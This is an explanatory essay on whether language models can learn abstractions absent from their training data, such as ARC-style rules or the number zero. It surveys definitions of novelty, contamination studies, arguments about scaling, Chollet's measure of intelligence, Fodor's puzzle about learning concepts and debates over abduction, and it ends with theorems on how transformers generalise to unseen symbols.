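# Can language models learn abstractions beyond their training data, and does general reasoning need it?

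## What counts as learning a new abstraction

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing and program code. An abstraction is a reusable rule, concept or procedure that captures what many particular cases share, such as "add the digits and carry the ten" or "prime number". Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn abstractions that its training data did not contain, and about whether a machine must do so before it can reason generally. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use words loosely. "New", for example, can mean an old method applied to fresh numbers or a concept that nobody had before.

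### Where a model can learn

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units whose connections each have an adjustable strength, or weight. Training changes the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the network a huge body of text, cut into word fragments (tokens), and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model. Developers then refine the base model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers to, for example, a maths problem with a checkable solution, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The weights normally stay fixed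 when people use the model. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both change the model's weights permanently. Pretraining gives the model text to imitate, while reinforcement learning can work with only a problem and a score, so the model could in principle find, by trial and error, a procedure that nobody wrote down. In-context learning happens during use, when the model follows examples or instructions that the user puts in the prompt. The weights don't change, so what the model learned is lost when the conversation ends, unless surrounding software has saved it. In test-time training, an engineer briefly updates the weights on the few worked examples that come with a single task, then has the adjusted model answer.

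"Beyond the training data" has to be defined relative to a stage of training. For example, a procedure that was missing from the pretraining text and emerged during reinforcement learning is new relative to the base model, but the finished model already has it.

### A rule from two examples

In the puzzle below, letters stand for coloured cells and dots for empty ones. Puzzles of this form make up the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known test for AI systems.

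```
Example 1          Example 2          New case

B . .    B . .     . . .    . . .     . G .    ? ? ?
. . . →  B . .     . . R →  . . R     . . . →  ? ? ?
. . .    B . .     . . .    . . R     . . .    ? ? ?
```

Both examples follow the rule "extend the coloured cell down to the bottom edge", so the answer is a green column in the middle. Neither example has a green cell or anything in the middle column, so memorising them would not help. The rule is the abstraction. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), a set of tests for video models, defines abstraction in nearly the same way, as the extraction of generalisable patterns from particular instances.

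A right answer doesn't prove that a solver found the right rule. Example 1 also fits the rule "fill the whole column". Example 2 rules this out, because the cell above the red one stays empty, but a solver that ignored Example 2 and used that rule would still get the new case right. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) gives every puzzle ten test grids for this sort of reason. It also separates abstraction within a task, such as finding the rule above, from abstraction across tasks, such as seeing that the edge is a stopping place both in this puzzle and in one where shapes slide sideways to the wall.

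### Counting the symbols saved

An abstraction also shortens descriptions by a measurable amount. Description length is the number of symbols needed to write down a rule together with the data it explains. Suppose a five-step pattern appears eight times in a collection of drawing programs. Writing it out each time takes 40 symbols. Naming it reduces the total to 14: five symbols for the body, one for the name and eight for the uses. In general, a pattern of *n* steps used *k* times takes *nk* symbols without a name and *n* + 1 + *k* with one. A five-step pattern used only once is therefore longer with a name (seven symbols) than without one (five).

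Programs that build a library, a stored collection of named abstractions, work on this principle. In *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022), a good abstraction is the one that makes a set of programs smallest once they are rewritten to use it. In an example from *babble* (2022), a single function for a scaled polygon shrinks a set of drawing programs from 208 elementary parts to 72, including the function's own definition. If the definition weren't counted, a learner could score well by giving each whole program a name, which would explain nothing.

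An abstraction can be worth having for what it saves on future tasks as well as on old data. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, start from the standard score for a helper (a named piece of program), which is its size times the number of programs that contain it. For the five-step pattern in eight programs, that is 5 × 8 = 40, the gross saving before subtracting the 14 symbols that using the helper requires. They asked 60 people to build geometric patterns from a few primitives (basic pieces) and let them save any intermediate piece for later puzzles. In one of the two experiments, each run of four patterns shared a hidden component, so spotting it early saved work on later patterns. The participants' choices fitted a strategy of shortening future tasks. Algorithms that shortened only past tasks did not reproduce those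 choices, and neither did GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on its low reasoning setting.

### Four grades of novelty

Results about "new" abstractions become comparable once they sit on one scale.

| Grade | What the model does | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Applies an abstraction it already has to unfamiliar material | A model that learned long addition on five-digit numbers adds two eight-digit numbers | Right answers on material absent from training, where the rule itself was present |
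| Recombination | Puts known abstractions together in an unseen way | A model has seen programs that sort lists and programs that delete repeats, never both at once, and writes one that does both | Each part present in training, the combination absent |
| Acquisition | Learns an abstraction absent from training from examples or a description supplied later | The prompt defines *a* ⊕ *b* as 2*a* + *b*, and the model works out that 3 ⊕ 4 = 10 | Failure before the lesson, success on fresh cases after it |
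| Invention | Produces a useful abstraction that neither training nor prompt supplied | A model that met only arithmetic without zero introduces a number for 3 − 3 and works out how to add it | The abstraction absent from both sources, and useful on later problems |

The distinction between recombination and acquisition is the easiest to challenge. A sceptic can say that ⊕ is just doubling and adding, which are both familiar, and the same objection applies to almost anything a prompt can define. The philosopher Jerry Fodor extended this objection to concept learning in general, in an argument that Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) revisit in *Nothing from Something*. He argued that a learner can never learn a more powerful concept that its present vocabulary cannot express, because it cannot frame that concept as a hypothesis. Any concept it can express, on this view, was already within its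 reach.

Description length offers a way to handle this. The five-step pattern could be expressed from the start, but it later became a unit that a single symbol could represent. Such units can make a solution much easier to find. Ten primitives can form 10²⁰ different sequences of length twenty, too many for any search to get through. If the right sequence consists of four five-step pieces, each with its own symbol, the searcher has fourteen symbols to choose from and only four places to fill, which gives 14⁴ = 38,416 possibilities. It therefore makes sense to count an abstraction as new when training did not contain it as a reusable unit, even if its ingredients were there. This definition requires someone to decide what the units were, and two careful people may decide differently.

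Zeng and colleagues' own experiment shows the difference between acquiring an abstraction and inventing one. They trained models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on short sums in which zero was never one of the numbers to add or subtract and never the whole answer, though the symbol "0" did occur in answers such as 10. No model generalised to sums like 2 + 6 + 0. When the researchers mixed 64 sums with zero into the 10,000 training examples, a model already trained on language got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 such sums it got more than 90%. On the scale above, the models failed to invent zero, but this one acquired it from examples. Two models with a billion weights also failed to find zero unaided, but these are still small, and none of the models wrote out intermediate steps.

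Models can also learn a new abstraction from a description alone. Zimmerman (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described to several models, in plain language, fictional languages whose rules conflicted with common patterns in ordinary text. The models' output shifted in the direction the rules required and sometimes matched a complex translation key exactly.

Invention is harder to test because nobody can write the answer key beforehand, so someone has to judge the output. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well models choose experiments in AI research, sorted 540 proposals from 18 models into four classes, from "Tuned" (a recipe that already exists in a paper or as a software default) up to "Invented". It found no "Invented" work among these proposals or among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. That is enough tries for the absence to be meaningful, but the tasks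 scored efficient progress, and a model can do well on them without being original.

Older scales only partly match this one. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) adapts for language models: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring a space of ideas whose rules stay fixed, and transforming the rules themselves. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, has problems for each. A combination problem might require using greatest common divisors together with finding the roots of polynomials, an exploration problem might go from octagons to dodecagons, and a transformation problem might require working backwards instead of counting cases. Exploration is roughly transfer, and transformation is closest to invention. Acquisition has no counterpart because Boden was classifying what a mind produces, not what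 it is taught. A model that solves a transformation problem by working backwards may have seen that trick in pretraining, in which case it has only transferred it.

### Why absence from the training data is hard to show

Contamination casts doubt on most of the evidence. It is the presence of test material, or close relatives of it, in the training data, and the close relatives are harder to deal with. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. An exact duplicate contains a test item word for word, while a semantic duplicate has the same logic in a different form. For example, one programming exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does the same job in a different way.

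The search covered all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. It found semantic duplicates for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the items in a set of CodeForces competition problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because a language model judged about a hundred candidates per item and dataset, and even a low rate of false alarms adds up over that many judgments. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs. The training experiment does not depend on these percentages. After further training on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, Olmo 3 gained about 20 percentage points on the other half as well. It gained nothing on a related test, though it scored close to chance there. A benchmark score can therefore rise on "unseen"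 items while the model learns little that it can use elsewhere.

One possible test is the measure of novelty in *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), which is the distance in meaning between a model's output and the nearest training document. This measure requires access to the corpus, and it tracks content more than method. Spiesberger and colleagues found that many close neighbours of a test item were not duplicates of it. A correct sum with unseen numbers could be far from every document and still be plain transfer.

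Outsiders cannot run such a search on the training data of the leading commercial models. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same size range. Both companies also list synthetic data, which AI models generated. An abstraction can therefore enter training through text that another model wrote a few months earlier, and a search of everything people have published would miss it.

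The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries. In its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the lab could find no summary for 46 models. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the particular websites it crawled and that most did not state which version of Common Crawl they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

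Researchers can control what a model has seen by training it from scratch on data they choose. Zeng and colleagues removed mathematical symbols and most numerals from a web corpus and kept 45% of its documents. This makes it possible to be fairly confident about what the training data lacked, but the model is far smaller than the ones people argue about. Researchers can test the largest models on rules invented after training ended, but then they have to argue that those rules aren't existing ones in a different form.

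### Whether general reasoning needs it

General reasoning means solving unfamiliar problems across many domains after little experience. This is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A chess program lacks general reasoning because it only plays chess. A system that could master any subject would also lack it if it needed a million practice problems for each one.

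Whether models learn new abstractions is a separate question from whether general reasoning requires it. The second depends largely on how many unfamiliar problems can be solved with abstractions that people have already written down. If nearly all can, a model that only recombines those abstractions might still reason generally, because it has so many to draw on. A system might also invent a useful concept in one area of mathematics but still lack general reasoning, for example if it can't learn a card game from a page of rules.

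*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), which argues for specialised systems, claims that deep reasoning depends on abstractions as its stable building blocks. It also claims that abundant data do not guarantee the right abstractions when training covers too few combinations. These two claims are often made together, but either could be true and the other false. Reasoning could also need abstractions without needing to form new ones after training.

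Under this definition, if an unfamiliar problem depends on a rule that training did not contain, whoever solves it must at least acquire that rule. They may not have to invent it, since a manual or a few worked examples may supply it.

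## The argument that more data will not be enough

Anyone who meets a problem that turns on an unfamiliar rule has to get the rule from somewhere. Several researchers start from this fact and conclude that training language models on ever more text will not produce general reasoning. Their arguments differ a good deal, but most of them fit this outline:

1. General reasoning includes solving problems that depend on abstractions missing from the training data.
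2. Training on a fixed body of data gives a model only the abstractions that the data contain or imply.
3. A general reasoner therefore needs some further mechanism that forms new abstractions.

The opposing position, the scaling hypothesis, is that bigger models, more data and more computing power will be enough. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of cooperating AI agents, quotes Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, who wrote in 2022 that scaling could produce an agent that handles many tasks and learns others from little extra data. Supporters can point to a long record. Transformer's news feature *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human ways of thinking. Although the feature is about researchers who doubt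 scaling, it finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

The main quantitative evidence comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. Returns diminish with scale. If ten times the resources remove a fifth of the avoidable error, the next tenfold increase removes only a fifth of what remains. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that scaling laws are observed trends, like Moore's Law, not laws of nature. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes whether the gains will continue from whether they carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The numbered argument is about unfamiliar tasks, so a smooth scaling curve doesn't refute it.

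### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true of some problems, because science and mathematics have repeatedly needed concepts that nobody had. It is much less clear that such problems make up a large part of general reasoning. Most people can reason without ever inventing a mathematical concept. For example, an adviser applying a tax law passed last month already knows what thresholds, rates and exemptions are, and can learn anything new from the text of the law. The adviser has to recombine known concepts and perhaps acquire new ones, but doesn't have to invent any.

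A defender of premise 1 can answer that people invent small abstractions all the time. The volunteers in Hernandez Cano and colleagues' pattern-building experiment made their own helpers, which nobody had taught them, and chose ones that would save work later. If everyday reasoning depends on frequent small inventions like these, the premise covers far more than the great discoveries. This seems a better defence than an appeal to Einstein because it concerns what ordinary reasoners do.

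Premise 2 depends on what "imply" means. If a model could learn only what is written outright in its data, it could never add two numbers that it hadn't seen added, and trained models can. If "imply" covers everything that follows logically, the premise excludes very little. A few axioms of arithmetic imply theorems that nobody has found after centuries of work, so a corpus containing the axioms would imply all of those theorems. It is more useful to ask which implications a given training method can extract, and answering that requires experiments.

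Training on text can also teach a model how to learn. Textbooks, manuals and forum posts often introduce a term and then use it, so a network has to learn the term from the passage itself to predict the rest well. This is one plausible source of in-context learning. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed this ability in 2020, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. Training on a fixed body of text can therefore produce a mechanism for learning rules that the text doesn't contain, though the model retains them only for the length of a conversation. This partly meets the requirement in the argument's conclusion.

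Frontier systems have also moved away from the setup in premise 2, since reinforcement learning and long chains of thought let a model try one approach, detect a failure and try another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts the computing power used when a model runs as part of scaling, alongside models and data. Supporters of scaling can argue that scale produced these mechanisms, since writing out intermediate steps helped mainly large models when researchers first tried it. Critics can argue that developers had to add the mechanisms because data weren't enough. The history fits both accounts. People still disagree about whether the mechanisms now in use form abstractions well enough, and the numbered argument can't settle that.

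Remarks by people who run AI companies don't settle the question either. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that researchers will find a new architecture that is as big a gain as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Marcus takes this as a concession, but someone can expect a better design and still think the present one would reach general reasoning, more slowly or at greater cost.

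### Skill that data can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring skill. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. A machine can reach the same skill without that ability, because its developers can supply built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, the table can master any video game. But adding data never improves its ability to generalise, because its measure of similarity stays fixed. If someone swapped the game's left and right controls, the stored steering actions would all be wrong, and the table would need new data to correct them.

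He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 resembled such tables. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet's proposed measure asks how much a system gets out of what it starts with and what it sees. In simplified form, for a fixed level of skill, it is the average over many tasks of

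generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 8, so a test of skill alone would give them equal scores. Both start with 2 units of relevant prior knowledge, but one needs 2 units of experience and the other needs 78. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives 8 ÷ (2 + 2) = 2 for the first system and 8 ÷ (2 + 78) = 0.1 for the second.

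Supporters of scaling can reply that more data also improves a model's ability to learn. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in R&D World that after better pretraining a model learns faster from its own mistakes and needs to make fewer of them. How far this answers Chollet depends on what counts as experience. A model that learns a new card game from a page of rules is highly efficient if only the page counts. If the trillions of tokens in pretraining count too, it is much less efficient than an adult, who has read far less. Chollet's formula lowers a learner's score for relevant prior knowledge as well as experience, so the adult scores higher. Someone who only wants to know whether the model can cope with the next unfamiliar game would count only the page.

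Chollet also allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly. He argued that high skill at a task known in advance could not show that they had. He makes a good case about what counts as evidence, but he does not prove that scaling must fail.

Critics have questioned the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built from one class of abstraction puzzles may measure only aptitude at those puzzles, so a system could pass it and still be poor at learning other things.

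### A concept the learner cannot yet express

Chollet asks how much data a learner needs, but Jerry Fodor doubted in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that anyone could learn a basic new concept at all. He argued that a child learning the word "seven" would first have to guess that it applies to collections of seven things, and that the child could make this guess only if they already had the concept.

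The developmental psychologist Susan Carey proposed a solution, which she called bootstrapping, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Young children first learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" like a nursery rhyme. The words are placeholders, with a fixed order and almost no meaning. Over many months, children work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three", helped by an early ability to keep track of a few objects at once. They then notice that each step along the list corresponds to adding one object, and they extend this to the rest of the list. "Seven" gets its meaning from its place in the list, so the child never had to state that meaning beforehand.

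Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the last step assumes too much. The first few number words a child knows also fit a list that eventually loops back to the start, as the hours on a clock do. To rule out the loop, the child needs some idea that the numbers go on without repeating, which is a large part of what the child was supposed to learn. Carey's account may therefore describe how children combine abilities they already have. That would still be a gain in what they can do, even if Fodor would deny that they had learned a new primitive.

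If Fodor's puzzle rules out machines learning new concepts, it rules out children learning them too. The possible settings of a neural network's weights are fixed before training begins, so in one sense the network could already express every concept it will ever learn. The same is true of a brain, because biology limits its possible states. In practice, the difficulty is finding the right concept among an enormous number of possible ones.

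Carey's account suggests a more specific doubt about language models. Training on text gives a model many placeholders, since it sees how millions of words relate to one another. But the child in Carey's account also has a separate grasp of small collections of objects, which gives the first few number words their meaning. A critic could argue that a model trained on text has the placeholders but lacks this grasp of objects. However, people write a great deal about objects, so the model may learn some of that structure from text.

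### A theory with almost no error to correct

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument about physics, using three kinds of inference taken from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose that rain always wets the lawn. Deduction applies this rule to a case, so if it rained last night, the lawn is wet. Induction infers the rule from many rainy days and wet lawns. Abduction starts from a surprise, such as a wet lawn after a dry night, and guesses an explanation, such as a sprinkler. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents them from making the abductive "jump" to new scientific premises.

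Zahavy's case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost everything that physicists could measure. It assumed that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Newton had confirmed this to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later improved the precision to one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its prediction error. Zahavy argues that because Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce, nothing would have pushed a learning machine to develop a new theory of space and time.

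Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in an accelerating elevator in deep space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. These thought experiments led him to the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy attributes this step to embodied simulation, the mental replay of physical experience. He therefore recommends world models, systems that simulate an environment in which an AI can act. He grants that a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. He also thinks such a model could have helped with a mistake in 1913, when Einstein and Marcel Grossmann wrongly rejected equations that were nearly right.

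Zahavy's own history weakens the claim that there was no signal to learn from. Newton's theory of gravity matched measurements almost perfectly, but it has gravity acting instantly at any distance, which contradicts special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such contradictions and says that choosing the axioms to resolve them is harder. That is fair, but a system rewarded for consistency would at least have had a reason to start looking for a resolution.

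Zahavy also considers the reply that general relativity shortens the description of nature by treating inertia and gravity together. He answers that the theory had to become more complicated before it became simpler, so a system that favors shorter descriptions might have patched Newton's theory by positing a planet like Vulcan. This is a good objection to a learner that accepts only immediate improvements, but it is weaker against a search that temporarily keeps some unpromising candidates.

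Most published replies dispute the claim that abduction needs a body. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, focuses on "identity abduction", the guess that two separately developed structures are the same. A guess counts only if the prompt did not supply the match, the guess states exactly which object corresponds to which, and it has a consequence that someone can check independently. The check must come after the guess. Farmer describes a model that received a diagram from work on gravitational memory, the lasting distortion that gravitational waves leave. The model proposed, and then verified, that the central mathematical structure matched one that cosmologists use to map mass from the bending of light.

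As Farmer says, one such case can refute a universal "cannot" but doesn't show how often models succeed. It also ranks low on the scale of novelty, because the model recombined two structures that human scientists had already developed. Farmer's case is therefore evidence that discovery doesn't require a body at the moment it happens, but it leaves open whether a model could invent a principle like Einstein's.

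Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as another counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in separate units, each equal to a constant times the frequency (*E* = *hν*). He needed no bodily experience for this. On their account, he was responding to a contradiction, since classical physics predicted that a hot body would give off infinite energy. They conclude that abduction requires a system that incurs a physical penalty for being wrong, and that a model running with fixed weights incurs none. As evidence, they cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder causal tasks while the spread of its output probabilities barely changed.

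Those results suggest that the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. They don't show that physical consequences for errors would fix this, and reinforcement learning already penalises errors during training. Balani and Panda also simplify the history. Planck found his radiation formula in October 1900 by fitting it to new measurements, and then looked for a derivation. Physicists began to speak of an "ultraviolet catastrophe" about a decade later. Planck's work is still a good example of abduction without a body, but his reliance on measurements makes it a poor example of discovery without data.

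Balani and Panda also report a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. Einstein couldn't have taken that route in 1907, because quantum field theory didn't exist, but it shows that the equations can be reached without imagining an elevator. Balani and Panda discuss work by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who argue that a plausible hypothesis from a model isn't proof of abduction, because the training text is full of explanations that people have already worked out. This objection applies to any test of the "jump" that has a model rediscover relativity.

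Zahavy's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. He limits the case for physical simulation to the physical sciences and says that mathematics may need something different. He also says that ARC puzzles, like the coloured-cell puzzle in the previous section, require an abductive leap because two to five examples are too few for statistics. By that standard, a solver can make small leaps without a body, and his argument about embodiment concerns the rarer leaps that lead to a new theory.

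### Gaps in what the data cover

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* makes a claim about data coverage that concerns new combinations of familiar parts, which demand less of a model than a scientific revolution would. If there were 200 basic operations, they would form 40,000 ordered pairs and eight million ordered triples. If most of the text uses the same thousand pairs, doubling the text mostly adds more examples of those pairs. The model can do well on average and still fail on a rare combination whose parts it has seen many times.

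The paper cites evidence that the variety of examples can matter more than their number, and that on some tasks the amount of data needed grows with the number of independent factors. It also cites evidence, however, that when a network consists of separate modules that match the structure of the task, a constant number of examples can be enough even as the task grows. As a remedy, it proposes writing down a field's abstractions explicitly, for example as a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), and generating training problems from them.

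That remedy is still more data, but better chosen. The paper therefore casts much more doubt on the value of sheer volume than on training itself. It also doesn't explain where new abstractions come from, since human experts would supply them. The paper observes that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding, where rigorous abstractions already exist. Another possible explanation is that computers can check answers most easily in those fields, so reinforcement learning works best there.

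### What a good abstraction saves

Named units can greatly shrink a search. Suppose a system has ten primitives and the solution takes 12 steps, so there are 10¹² (a trillion) candidate sequences. Adding five abstractions that each pack four steps into one symbol gives the system 15 symbols. If three of these abstractions in a row make up the solution, the system needs to search only 15³ = 3,375 three-symbol sequences.

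Adding abstractions shrinks the search only if they are well chosen. If none of the five fits the problem, the system still needs 12 steps but now has 15 options at each, which gives 15¹² candidates, or about 130 trillion. That is about 130 times as many as without the abstractions. If one of them fits and replaces four steps, the solution shrinks to nine symbols and the search to 15⁹, about 38 billion candidates. With five extra symbols, the search is smaller than the original only if the solution shrinks to ten symbols or fewer.

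| Library | Symbols available | Length of solution | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten primitives only | 10 | 12 | 1 trillion |
| Five abstractions added, solution uses three in a row | 15 | 3 | 3,375 |
| Five added, solution uses one of them once | 15 | 9 | 38 billion |
| Five added, none of them fits | 15 | 12 | 130 trillion |

These figures assume a blind search, but a trained model assigns high probability to promising steps and can ignore most of the sequences. If its predictions justified considering only two options at each of the 12 steps, it would have 2¹² = 4,096 candidates to search, nearly as few as with the ideal library. Good guidance can therefore partly substitute for new abstractions, at least on problems that resemble earlier ones. On an unfamiliar problem the guidance may be wrong, which would make a compact vocabulary more useful.

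Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that people form abstractions because their memory, time and patience are limited. A person who can compare only a few things at once has to group them. Finding one concept among a million may take a million looks if the person checks them one by one. If the concepts sit in a hierarchy with ten branches at every level, 60 looks are enough, ten at each of six levels. In general, the number of looks falls from *N* to roughly *C* log *N*, where *C* is both the number of branches at each level and the base of the logarithm. This works only if the heading on each branch makes clear what lies beneath it.

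Tedium and frustration also play a part in this account. In 1614, John Napier complained about long multiplications and the errors they caused, and offered logarithms as a remedy because they turn multiplication into addition. Under Aenugu's rule, a solver should look for a new abstraction when finding it and using it to solve the problem is expected to take less effort than continuing without it. Savings on later problems can also justify the search. An abstraction that takes 600 hours to find and saves 50 hours on each problem makes up for the search time after 12 problems.

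On this view, large models lack the pressure that drove Napier to invent logarithms, because they can make a clumsy method work by using more computing power. Aenugu suggests giving them signals like boredom and frustration, and suspects that novel abstractions may require changes to their architecture. The paper cites a small model's failure to invent zero but treats the general question as open.

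The contrast between limited people and unlimited machines is overstated, though. Developers train a fixed number of weights on trillions of tokens, which puts strong pressure on a model to compress, and long answers cost money. A search that grows tenfold with every step soon becomes too large for any computer, so machines reach the same bottleneck as people, only later. Aenugu also doesn't explain how a solver comes up with candidate abstractions, and acknowledges that no one has yet shown that boredom causes solvers to represent problems in new ways. The account explains when inventing an abstraction would be worthwhile, which is useful for designing a system, but it gives little reason to think that large models can't invent one.

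### What researchers expect

The survey that critics of scaling cite most often is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of its 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents rated how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human-level ability in all areas. The Decoder reported that 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

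The 76% is a clear majority, but it is hard to interpret. "Current AI approaches" covers much more than training on text, and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether it included the reasoning models that were just appearing. The question didn't mention abstraction, so a respondent could have answered "unlikely" because of models' poor memory, their unreliable planning or the price of electricity. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, with just over 55% choosing reasoning and 31% embodied AI, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475.

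In another question, closer to the argument about mechanisms, respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, that human-level reasoning would require. Among those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, and 38.2% said 25% or less. It's unclear what it would mean for a system to be half symbolic. For example, a language model that writes and runs programs might or might not qualify.

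Fortune (2025) contrasted the AAAI result with the optimistic forecasts of company leaders such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which it noted help to justify enormous spending on hardware and energy. This commercial interest is a reason to treat their forecasts with caution. But academic experts also have a weak forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, underestimated AI progress on three well-known benchmarks. Those forecasts were about the speed of progress, so their errors don't show that the AAAI respondents were wrong about where scaling leads.

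Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the latest report of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, published in November 2026, found that scaling is hitting limits. This is the judgment of an expert panel, so it doesn't show how many researchers now agree.

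## What has been proved about generalising to unseen symbols and tasks

A theorem settles a question for every model that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions are usually restrictive. Theorems about transformers often concern networks with a single layer or with weights chosen by hand, so their relevance to a commercial language model needs a separate argument.

### Same or different

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies template tasks. A template is a labelled string with placeholders, such as αα or αβ. Replacing the placeholders with actual symbols gives the training examples. In the "same or different" task, αα has the label +1 and αβ the label −1, so the training data might contain AA (+1), BB (+1), AB (−1) and BA (−1). The test uses symbols that never occurred in training. A model that has learned the relation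 labels CC as +1 and CD as −1, but memorising the training letters doesn't help with these strings. The framework also covers short programs with changing variable names and simple word problems with changing names and objects.

Gary Marcus argued in 1998 that neural networks do not learn such relations. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks, an older design, which fail on unseen symbols however much data they get. Such a network in effect compares two strings position by position. AA shares no letter with BB or BC, so the network treats them as equally different from AA. A transformer also has attention, which compares the positions within one string, so it can detect that AA and BB each repeat a symbol.

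Their theorem about transformers covers a network with one layer, in the limit of enormous width. Training adjusts only the last set of weights, and the rest keep their random starting values. Provided that no string fits two templates, the network learns any finite set of them, and its error on unseen symbols shrinks towards zero as the data grow in number and variety. In simplified form, the error is at most

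*C* × (√(1/*n*) + √(1/*ρ*)),

where *n* is the number of examples, *C* is a constant that depends on the task, and *ρ* measures variety. If any one symbol turns up in at most a fifth of the examples of a template, *ρ* is 5. That is the value for "same or different" with ten equally common letters, because each αβ example uses two of them. With 1,000 letters *ρ* is 500, and the second term is a tenth of what it was. Adding examples that use the same ten letters never reduces that term, so the guarantee requires varied data as well as plenty of it.

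The proof also suggested a remedy, so the researchers gave each attention head (one of the parallel units that compare symbols) one extra trainable number, which strengthens a symbol's match with itself. In their experiments, this cut the data needed by about a factor of ten.

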